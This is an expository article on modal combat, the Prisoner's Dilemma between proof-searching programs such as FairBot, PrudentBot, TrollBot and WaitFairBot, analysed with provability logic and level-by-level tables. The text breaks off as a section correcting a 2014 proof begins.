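There are no levels below level 0, so every box holds there. At each level, we first work out which boxes hold and then combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A modal agent's formula mentions the opponent's moves only inside boxes, so the agent's move at each level depends only on moves at lower levels. We can therefore fill in the table from left to right. The program's actual move is the one that eventually repeats forever.

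Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, none of these cases holds, but each level has one more true consistency statement than the level before.

Here are two FairBots:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot₁** | C | C | C | C | C |
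| **FairBot₂** | C | C | C | C | C |

Both programs cooperate at level 0 because every box holds there. At level 1, each box holds because the other program cooperated at level 0, so both cooperate again, and the same happens at every later level. The table also helps explain Löb's theorem. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every level. At level 0, □φ holds automatically, so φ holds too. Then □φ holds at level 1, and so does φ. By ordinary mathematical induction, φ holds at every level.

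Against DefectBot, FairBot starts in the same way but does not continue:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D |

FairBot never really cooperates with DefectBot, even though it plays C at level 0, because that level represents an inconsistent PA. From level 1 onwards, FairBot's boxed condition is false because DefectBot defected at a lower level.

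FairBot against CupodBot is more interesting because both programs change their moves:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **CupodBot** | D | C | C | C | C |

At level 0 both boxes hold, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At level 1 both boxes fail, because at level 0 CupodBot did not cooperate and FairBot did not defect. Each program now makes its default move, and neither box can recover. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, in agreement with the argument in the previous section. (Duclaux and colleagues prove the same result for versions of the two programs that read proofs only up to a fixed length.)

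An agent of rank 1 adds a row for each side match. TrollBot's move against FairBot depends on how FairBot plays against DefectBot, so we need that row first:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TrollBot against FairBot** | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against TrollBot** | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Each row follows the one above it with a delay of one level, and both players end up defecting. An exercise on Arbital is to work out whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It does not, because its row against DefectBot is C, D, D, …, which makes its row against itself C, C, D, D, ….

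The tables are also useful for checking algebra. Arbital's worked example matches FairBot against a program with the formula ¬□p, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Arbital correctly finds by substitution that this program's move is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but then calls that sentence false. It means that PA+1 is consistent, which is true. In the table, the program's row is D, D, C, C, … and FairBot's is C, D, D, D, …, so the program cooperates and FairBot defects.

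### Why the table stops changing

Let m be the total number of boxed formulas in the match and its side matches. This number is finite because each side match pairs X, or an agent that X's definition relies on, with Y, or an agent that Y's definition relies on.

All m boxes hold at level 0. If a box fails at level n, its content failed at some level below n. That level is also below every later level, so the box stays false.

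Now suppose that no box turns false between level n and level n+1. The moves depend only on which boxes hold, so they are the same at both levels, and so is the truth value of every box's content. If a box holds at level n+1, its content was true at level n, so it is also true at level n+1, and the box holds at level n+2. The same argument applies to every later level, so nothing changes after level n.

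At least one box turns false at every step until the values stop changing. Since there are only m boxes, the values must stop changing by level m. The match between FairBot and TrollBot reaches this limit, with three boxes and a last change at level 3. The match between FairBot and CupodBot has two boxes, but both turn false at level 1.

This makes calculating the result far easier than carrying out the agents' proof searches. FairBot would search forever for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, but someone who knows the two formulas can find the result by calculating only levels 0 and 1.

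### Why the last move is the real one

The levels describe hypothetical cases, so we need a reason to trust the value at which a table settles. The fixed-point theorem lets us replace each move in a match with a formula that contains no letters. This leaves the table unchanged, because everything GL proves holds at every level. We then only need to show that each box really has the truth value at which it settles.

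Let □χ be a box whose content χ first fails at level n. The aim is to show that PA proves □χ ↔ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. We start with the innermost boxes and work outwards, so by the time we reach □χ, we have replaced any boxes inside χ by ⊤ or by sentences such as □⊥ and □□⊥. PA can go through the possible combinations of these sentences level by level, and in this way it proves two implications:

1. □ⁿ⊥ → χ, because χ holds at every level below n.
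2. χ → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥), because χ fails at level n, the only level at which □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds and □ⁿ⊥ does not.

Adding a box to both sides of line 1 gives □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □χ, and doing the same to line 2 gives □χ → □(□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥). By GL's version of Löb's theorem, with □ⁿ⊥ as φ, the right-hand side of the second implication implies □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. So □χ and □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ are equivalent.

The sentence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ means that PA+n is inconsistent, which is false if PA is sound. So □χ is false, as in the table. If instead χ holds at every level, PA can prove χ by going through the same cases, so □χ is true, which also matches the table. An agent's move is a combination of boxes, so it matches the table too.

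The proof also shows how strong a system one needs to verify a result. If a match stops changing by level m, every box that fails is equivalent to one of □⊥, □□⊥, …, □ᵐ⊥. PA+m refutes all of these, so it proves both players' moves. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that for each pair of agents in their paper, some PA+n decides the match, and the calculation by levels extends this to all modal agents. It doesn't extend to all programs, because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, one can easily write a pair whose moves no PA+n decides.

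### The limits of a modal agent's foresight

A modal agent's formula contains a fixed number of boxes, which limits what the agent can detect about an opponent. For example, the program with the formula ¬□⊥ cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. It cooperates with everyone, but its row in the table is D, C, C, …, and the D at level 0 is enough to make FairBot defect. That D corresponds to the fact that PA cannot prove its own consistency and therefore cannot prove that this program cooperates.

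A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 does cooperate with this program. Its formula is □(¬□⊥ → p), which does not depend on the opponent's move at level 0. *Is there only one FairBot?* reports that differently written formulas kept turning out to be equivalent to □p, and suggests that perhaps every rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is FairBot. The PA+1 version is a counterexample, because it has rank 0, is unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, and cooperates with its own copy at every level, yet differs from FairBot in a real match.

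Using a stronger system only changes which opponent causes the difficulty. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n still defects against the program that cooperates if and only if PA+n is consistent. In these examples, failing to find a proof even helps FairBot, since the opponent cooperates regardless and FairBot gets 3 instead of 2.

Defecting against DefectBot can prevent mutual cooperation with opponents that reciprocate. Suppose that X defects against DefectBot and that its moves have settled by level n. Another opponent could defect against every program at all levels below n, and from then on cooperate only with programs that cooperate from level n onwards. X's move at level n depends only on moves at lower levels, so X defects there, as it does against DefectBot, and loses the chance of mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues define a family of such opponents, called WaitFairBot.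 They report that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow member of the family, though they only sketch the proof.

### Checks by computer

Barasz and colleagues checked their paper's results with a program, written by two of them, that takes the formulas of two agents and calculates their moves. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, the program is written in Haskell and runs efficiently. Such a program is built on the assumption that levels give the right answer. Checking the theory itself requires a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

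Such proofs now exist for much of the theory, written in the proof assistant Lean. *ModalAgents*, a 2026 library by A. M. Berns, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest predecessor of their own work, and note that it places no limit on proof length and has no evaluator to run the programs. The library therefore complements the Haskell program, which calculates results but does not prove theorems.

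The underlying logic took longer to mechanise. Computer-checked proofs of Gödel's theorems date from Shankar's work in 1986, and several groups had since mechanised parts of GL. But according to Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, nobody had reported a full treatment of the incompleteness theorems inside arithmetic, or any treatment of the link between GL and arithmetic. They completed both of Gödel's theorems in Lean in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025, without AI-generated code. Calculating a match requires only the easier direction of that link, which is that theorems of GL translate into theorems of PA. Solovay's theorem shows that GL also proves every general law of provability in PA that its formulas can express.

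## Can a program cooperate with its like and still defect against those who always cooperate?

When FairBot meets CooperateBot, both cooperate and each gets 2. But CooperateBot always cooperates, so FairBot could have gotten 3 by defecting. DefectBot and CliqueBot do get 3 against CooperateBot, but neither cooperates with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and still defects against CooperateBot.

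It isn't obvious that such a program exists. The work began at a workshop in April 2013, and LaVictoire, who co-wrote the paper, announced the results on the online forum LessWrong. An earlier candidate called Masquerade did almost everything on the list but did not reach mutual cooperation with the original FairBot. According to the announcement, Barasz and colleagues found nothing better until two of them had written their program to calculate matches.

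### PrudentBot

The program they found is PrudentBot. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if X passes two tests:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

FairBot also uses the first test, which makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The second test checks that X doesn't cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

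PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency. So, with PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the definition becomes

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D)

PrudentBot is therefore a modal agent of rank 1, with DefectBot on its list. In the calculation by levels, ¬□⊥ is false at level 0 and true at every later level, so the second test depends only on what X does against DefectBot at level 1 and above.

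| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C | C |

CooperateBot always passes the first test. At level 1 it still passes the second, because the only lower level is level 0. From level 2 up, the second test also covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails the test and PrudentBot defects. The second test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥, the false statement that PA+1 is inconsistent. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot therefore requires PA+2.

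FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, so it passes PrudentBot's second test at every level. PrudentBot's rule for this match therefore reduces to the first test, PB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(PB) = C], where FB is FairBot. This is FairBot's rule, so the two cooperate by the argument for two FairBots. PrudentBot's row against DefectBot is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot also passes the second test, and two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument.

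The next table gives the row program's payoff in each match, followed by the row program's move and the column program's move.

| | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 (C, C) | 2 (C, C) | 2 (C, C) | 1 (D, D) |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 (C, C) | 2 (C, C) | 3 (D, C) | 1 (D, D) |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 (C, C) | 0 (C, D) | 2 (C, C) | 0 (C, D) |
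| **DefectBot** | 1 (D, D) | 1 (D, D) | 3 (D, C) | 1 (D, D) |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three in every column. It gains one point on FairBot, against CooperateBot, and gives up nothing elsewhere in the table. (Other opponents can reverse this.)

### Why the second test needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails, and it takes PA+1 to prove that the search fails.

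If we use PA for both tests instead, Barasz and colleagues warn, the variant can no longer cooperate with itself. Calculating by levels shows that it cannot cooperate with any modal agent. To pass both tests, an opponent would have to cooperate with the variant and defect against DefectBot at every level, including level 0. But every box holds at level 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against all opponents. It therefore fails at least one test, and the variant defects from level 1 onwards. A reply in the discussion of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues makes the general point that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA cannot prove that it defects against another.

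Running its second test in PA+1 lets PrudentBot cooperate with FairBot and with itself, but not with every opponent that reciprocates. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the example of the program with the formula □□p, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and applying PA's soundness twice shows that it can't be exploited. But its row against DefectBot is C, C, D, D, …, and the C at level 1 makes it fail PrudentBot's second test, so both defect. A second test in PA+2, which ignores levels 0 and 1, would let them cooperate.

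In general, a second test in PA+n ignores the first n levels. Barasz and colleagues point out that a larger n lets PrudentBot reach mutual cooperation with more programs at no risk, because the first test still keeps it from being exploited.

The choice of systems also matters when two PrudentBots meet. Let PrudentBot(a, b) be the version that uses PA+a for the first test and PA+b for the second. Against DefectBot, it plays C up to level a and D after that. For the two to cooperate, the other PrudentBot's second test must disregard those C's, so it must use a system above PA+a. The two cooperate if and only if each one's second system can prove that the other's first system is consistent. Barasz and colleagues stated this condition in the discussion, correcting an initial answer that two PrudentBots always cooperate.

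PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2), for instance, defect against each other. FairBots cooperate even when their axioms contradict each other, so PrudentBot is less tolerant than FairBot. Choosing a large second number restores most of that tolerance. For example, PrudentBot(0, 100) cooperates with both PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(99, 1000).

### Why PrudentBot has to look at another match

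PrudentBot's move against X depends partly on how X would play against DefectBot, although DefectBot isn't in the game. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a post proposing an alternative, objects that if the programs ran on real computers, PrudentBot would be reasoning about a world in which someone had replaced its code with DefectBot's. An opponent in that world might detect the change and behave oddly. A commenter replied that this worry doesn't apply to the formal game, where FairBot's move against DefectBot is simply a fact about another match.

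It would still be simpler to use a modal agent of rank 0, which does without the other match. Barasz and colleagues prove that no such agent can do what PrudentBot does, because if X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ(p) be X's formula, and let A be the sentence that X cooperates with FairBot.

1. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □A. So PA proves A ↔ φ(□A).
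2. CooperateBot always cooperates. So PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if φ(⊤).
3. PA proves A, by assumption, and therefore also proves □A. So PA proves □A ↔ ⊤.
4. By line 3, φ(□A) and φ(⊤) are provably equivalent. PA proves the first, so it proves the second, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, a rank-0 formula cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. The theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves A.

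The proof does leave a gap. A rank-0 agent can defect against everyone whose cooperation PA can prove, and cooperate with opponents whose cooperation only a stronger system can prove. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes such a program. It uses a weak system and a strong one, for which we can take PA and PA+1:

- If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
- Otherwise, if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
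- Otherwise, defect.

Its formula is ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p). Commenters suggested several names, including ExploitBot, used below.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBot against its own copy** | D | C | C | C | C |
| **ExploitBot against CooperateBot** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **ExploitBot against DefectBot** | D | C | D | D | D |
| **ExploitBot against FairBot** | D | D | D | D | D |
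| **FairBot against ExploitBot** | C | D | D | D | D |

ExploitBot cooperates with its own copy and scores 3 against CooperateBot, without checking how its opponent plays against any other program. Because ExploitBot plays D at level 0, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with its copy, so neither copy stops at the first line. But the same D makes FairBot defect against ExploitBot, and, as a commenter pointed out, both programs end up defecting.

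With unlimited proof searches, ExploitBot cannot cooperate with a FairBot that uses a sound system, although the post claims that it cooperates with some FairBots whose systems are strong enough. Suppose that a FairBot using a sound system T cooperates with ExploitBot. Then T contains a proof that ExploitBot cooperates. PA can check any finite proof, so PA proves that this FairBot finds it and cooperates. But ExploitBot defects whenever PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so T has proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. A FairBot with a sound system therefore always defects against ExploitBot, however strong the system is. One commenter felt that a program like ExploitBot goes too far in defecting against those who obviously cooperate.

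### FairBot's side of the blame

Another rank-0 program came up in the discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. It defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if and only if PA proves that both players will make the same move. It gets the same results as ExploitBot against these opponents, including mutual defection with FairBot.

Its proposer blamed FairBot. If FairBot's axioms were inconsistent, FairBot would prove everything and so cooperate with everyone, like CooperateBot, and the right move would be to defect against it. FairBot cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, so it cannot prove that the new program cooperates, and it defects. On this view, FairBot defects because the program would play correctly in a case that never arises. The reply was only that a good decision theory ought to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. A better reply, based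 on the payoffs, is that if PA is consistent, the program gains nothing from its plan for an inconsistent FairBot and loses a point against the real one because of it.

Someone else suggested that PrudentBot should first look for a chance to exploit its opponent. It would defect if PA proved that PrudentBot defects and its opponent cooperates, and would otherwise follow FairBot's rule. This version also plays D at level 0, so FairBot defects against it. Two copies of it defect against each other too, because each plays D at level 0 and the other responds with D at every later level.

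### Asking what would happen if I defected

There is another reason to find the second test unsatisfying. A player deciding whether to exploit X doesn't really care how X treats DefectBot. What matters is whether X would still cooperate *with this player* if the player defected. Payor's rule, A ↔ □(□A → B), already has the program consider the consequences of a proof that it cooperates, where A says that the program cooperates and B that its opponent does. It seems natural to add the consequences of a proof that it defects:

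A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B)

This program is meant to cooperate when its opponent would match either move, but it defects against everyone. At level 0 every boxed statement is true, including both □A and □¬A. The first half of the program's condition therefore requires the opponent to cooperate there, while the second half requires the opponent to defect, and no opponent can do both. The proposer eventually concluded that the problem looked fatal.

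PrudentBot's remedy, letting the second half ignore level 0, doesn't work here. The program would then play C at level 0, so □¬A would be false at every later level and □¬A → ¬B would be automatically true there. The second half would no longer exclude anyone, and the program would reduce to FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot.

SharkBot uses a weaker second condition. It defects if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate even while SharkBot provably defects:

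A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ ¬□(□¬A ∧ B)

SharkBot does defect against CooperateBot. Its proposer expected it to cooperate with itself and with FairBot too, but the levels give a different result:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SharkBot against its own copy** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **SharkBot against FairBot** | D | D | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against SharkBot** | C | D | D | D | D |

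Two SharkBots defect against each other. SharkBot does worse against FairBot, getting 0 because it cooperates while FairBot defects. SharkBot plays D at level 0, so □A is false from level 1 onwards, which makes □A → B true whatever the opponent does. An implication with a false first half is harmless in Payor's original rule, but here it makes SharkBot exploitable.

Both designs have rank 0, so the theorem rules out the combination their proposers wanted. An improved PrudentBot must either consult some other match or be built outside the modal framework.

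### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

All of this assumes that defecting against CooperateBot is an improvement. One might instead think FairBot is better for cooperating with programs that cooperate without checking its code.

Barasz and colleagues reply that this objection treats programs too much like people. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and not infect your friends. The cold virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to do this. With suitable payoffs, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus plays CooperateBot. Almost nobody would think you should cooperate in return by going out and infecting your friends.

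The announcement by Barasz and colleagues makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on you. Any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, because the world isn't neatly divided into agents and everything else. A program that cooperates with every CooperateBot would keep making concessions to things that don't notice them or respond.

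A trusting person is not a virus. The paper's answer is that if you care enough about the other player to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, your payoffs are different and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. It adds that a virus clever enough to predict its host and mutate accordingly would be worth negotiating with, but would not be a CooperateBot. Any moral concern for the other player therefore has to be settled before anyone writes down the payoffs. Once those are fixed at 3 and 2, the ordinary argument for defection applies in full to CooperateBot, because nothing Row does can change its move.

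A more practical worry is that PrudentBot may treat other programs as CooperateBots. It defects whenever it cannot prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, even if the opponent does. This happens with the program whose formula is □□p, and each player scores one point less as a result. A program designed to exploit CooperateBots should first check that its opponent is one. Using a stronger proof system for the second test makes such mistakes rarer.

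PrudentBot can also lose the cooperation of other programs by exploiting CooperateBot. A commenter on the paper by Barasz and colleagues described a series of programs modelled on tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move in a repeated game. Number 0 in the series is CooperateBot. Each later program simulates its opponent playing against the program before it, and copies the move the opponent makes there. PrudentBot defects against number 0, so number 1 defects against PrudentBot, and so does every program after it. FairBot cooperates with all of them and gets 2 from each, while PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from each of the others.

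PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against every CooperateBot it meets and one point less against every later program in the series. The reply to the commenter argued that this trade was acceptable because CooperateBots occur naturally and the imitators probably don't.

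## Does every strategy have an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with a rival?

PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against most of the tit-for-tat imitators, so it is not best against every opponent, but a cleverer program might be.

A *counter-strategy* to X is an opponent that defects against X but cooperates with some other program. X scores at most 1 against it and the other program scores at least 2, so a program with a counter-strategy cannot be best against every opponent. An opponent that defects against X is not enough to show this unless it also cooperates with another program. DefectBot, for example, defects against everyone, so a program that scores 1 against it has done as well as possible.

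### Judging a program by its text

If players may submit any program, every program X has a counter-strategy. Barasz and colleagues describe one that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, X gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. A copy of X with an added comment that doesn't affect how it plays makes the same move as X, but the opponent cooperates with it. The copy therefore gets 3 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates, two points more than X in either case.

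This answers the question for arbitrary programs, but the answer is rather trivial. The opponent ignores how X plays, so no improvement in X's play could help. As Barasz and colleagues note, a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs whose source code has an even number of characters.

A modal agent cannot do this, because it makes the same move against any two programs that PA proves to behave alike. X and its commented copy are two such programs, so a modal agent that defects against one also defects against the other. Opponents that treat X and its copy differently therefore don't rule out a best program in modal combat.

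### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This is enough to rule out a program that is best against every opponent. The table gives the row program's payoffs against DefectBot and TrollBot.

| | against DefectBot | against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 2 |
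| **the program □¬p** | 0 | 3 |
| **the program ¬□⊥** | 0 | 0 |

The best reply to DefectBot is to defect, which earns 1 instead of 0. But if a program defects against DefectBot, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with DefectBot, since PA is sound. TrollBot therefore defects against the program, and the program earns at most 1. A program that provably cooperates with DefectBot earns at least 2 against TrollBot.

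The program □¬p, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects, even gets 3 against TrollBot. It provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot provably cooperates with it. PA therefore cannot prove that TrollBot defects, so □¬p defects. The last program in the table, which cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, does badly against both opponents. It cooperates with DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this, so TrollBot defects against the program, which cooperates anyway.

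No program can be best against both DefectBot and TrollBot. To be best against DefectBot, a program must defect against it, but then it gets at most 1 against TrollBot, where other programs can get 3. This argument doesn't depend on the program being a modal agent, so it applies to every program that halts.

TrollBot is a counter-strategy to every program that defects against DefectBot, but not to programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To counter those that cooperate, we can reverse TrollBot's test and use the program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent *defects* against DefectBot. Because PA is sound, this program defects against every program that cooperates with DefectBot, and it cooperates with DefectBot itself.

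Every program that halts either cooperates with DefectBot or defects against it. So either TrollBot or its reverse is a counter-strategy to any such program.

### Any difference in behaviour is enough

Neither TrollBot nor its reverse treats FairBot differently from PrudentBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against both. The reverse of TrollBot also defects against both, because proving that either of them defects against DefectBot requires PA+1.

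Barasz and colleagues make a stronger claim that also covers such pairs. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, there is a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. They illustrate this with TrollBot but give no proof, though the calculation by levels gives a short one.

1. X's moves against W eventually stop changing, and so do Y's. Choose a level n late enough that neither changes from level n onwards.
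2. Let Z cooperate with an opponent V if and only if PA+n proves that V makes the same move against W as X really does. Write q for "the opponent cooperates with W". If X cooperates with W, Z's formula is □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → q), and if X defects, it is □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬q). Either way q is inside a box and W is the only agent on Z's list, so Z is a modal agent.
3. When Z plays X, the implication inside the box holds at every level. Below level n it holds because ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false there, and from level n onwards it holds because X has settled on its real move. So Z cooperates with X.
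4. When Z plays Y, the implication fails at level n, where ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true and Y makes the other move. The box is then false at every later level, so Z defects against Y.

Exchanging X and Y in this argument gives another modal agent, which cooperates with Y and defects against X.

For FairBot and PrudentBot, we can take CooperateBot as W, since FairBot cooperates with it and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot's row against CooperateBot settles at level 2, so we let Z cooperate with an opponent if and only if PA+2 proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot.

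| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **Z against FairBot** | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Z against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Z cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against FairBot. With PA or PA+1 in place of PA+2, Z would have defected against both, because neither system can prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Now let Z′ be the agent that cooperates if and only if PA+2 proves that its opponent *cooperates* with CooperateBot. The row programs earn the following:

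| | against Z | against Z′ |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot gets 3 from Z because Z also cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's second test. In his announcement of the paper, LaVictoire mentions modal agents that defect against PrudentBot but cooperate with DefectBot, FairBot or even CooperateBot. By the theorem, for any modal agent that ever plays differently from PrudentBot, some modal agent cooperates with it and defects against PrudentBot.

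A modal agent can sometimes treat two programs differently even when both make the same actual moves against every opponent. The program □¬p cooperates with DefectBot but not with □⊥, because PA can prove that DefectBot always defects but can't prove the same of □⊥. For the same reason, CupodBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with □⊥. So even among programs that always defect, none is best.

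The answer also depends on which programs count as rivals. JustBot, another agent from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same test, so the two make the same move against everyone. But JustBot does not check how the opponent treats JustBot, so a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact source code and defects against everything else gets 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can get 3, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot alike, and one that cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with JustBot and gets at most 2. Within modal combat JustBot is as safe as FairBot, but no modal agent is best against it if arbitrary programs count as rivals.

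### Losing without being punished

TrollBot seems unfair because it penalises programs for making the right move in a different match. Barasz and colleagues accept that any workable notion of "best" must allow for third parties that do this. One might therefore try to keep the idea of a best program by excluding opponents designed only to punish.

The tit-for-tat imitators make it difficult for a program to be best against every opponent, although copying an opponent's move is hardly spite. A program must defect to be best against number 0, which is CooperateBot, but number 1 copies that move and defects against the program. The commenter who proposed the series observed that, to reach mutual cooperation with the later imitators, a program must play less than its best against some earlier one. Changing a move from C to D gains 1 point in that match and loses 2 in the next. Against numbers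 0 to N, a program scores highest by cooperating with all but the last, for a total of 2N + 3 points, one more than FairBot.

The imitators still judge a program by its conduct in another match. WaitFairBot doesn't. For each number K, the corresponding WaitFairBot cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with *it*. Barasz and colleagues define it by the formula below, with WFB for WaitFairBot number K:

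WFB(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB) = C)

The first half is the claim that PA+K is consistent. If PA is sound, this is true, so WaitFairBot cooperates with exactly those opponents whose cooperation PA+K can prove, just as a FairBot with a stronger proof system would. WaitFairBot is unexploitable, has rank 0, and refers to no third party. But a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates would also prove that PA+K is consistent. PA+K cannot prove its own consistency, so an opponent needs at least PA+(K+1) to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates.

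¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false at every level up to and including K, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone at those levels, as DefectBot does. From level K+1 onwards, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K to the one just below the current level.

Suppose that X is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and that its move against DefectBot has settled by level K. Below level K, WaitFairBot defects against both X and the agents on X's list, just as DefectBot does, so X also defects against WaitFairBot at level K. That defection makes the second half of WaitFairBot's formula false at every later level, so WaitFairBot keeps defecting.

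Here are two matches with K = 2, one involving the ordinary FairBot and one involving a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+3.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against WaitFairBot₂** | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **WaitFairBot₂ against FairBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot in PA+3 against WaitFairBot₂** | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **WaitFairBot₂ against FairBot in PA+3** | D | D | D | C | C | C |

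The ordinary FairBot defects from level 1 onwards, before WaitFairBot₂ can cooperate. The FairBot using PA+3 disregards levels 0, 1 and 2, so it is still cooperating at level 2, where WaitFairBot₂ starts to check. Both cooperate from level 3 onwards, and each gets 2. Since WaitFairBot₂ is unexploitable, no program can do better against it.

A FairBot that uses PA+m reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot number K exactly when m is greater than K, so every WaitFairBot numbered m or higher defects against it. A modal agent can get every WaitFairBot to cooperate only if it cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot, for example, gets 2 against every WaitFairBot but 0 against DefectBot. Every modal agent therefore does worse than some other modal agent would against either DefectBot or some WaitFairBot. This proves a second time, without TrollBot, that no modal agent is best against all modal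 agents.

A program outside modal combat can achieve mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot in the family. Let PA+ω be the system that contains the axioms of every PA+n, and consider a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+ω. Suppose PA+K proves that this FairBot cooperates with WaitFairBot number K. PA+ω can verify that proof and also proves that PA+K is consistent, so it proves that WaitFairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates in return. PA itself can carry out this reasoning, so Löb's theorem for PA+K shows that the supposed proof exists, and the two programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues expected that a mild departure from the modal framework might remove some of the obstacles they found, and this one overcomes the family they described. But the same construction gives a new WaitFairBot that requires PA+ω to be consistent, and PA+ω cannot prove that this one cooperates with anybody.

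### A correction to the 2014 proof

The argument above confirms what Barasz and colleagues state about *mutual* cooperation with WaitFairBot. In a footnote, they sketch a proof intended to show the stronger claim that the agent itself defects against WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

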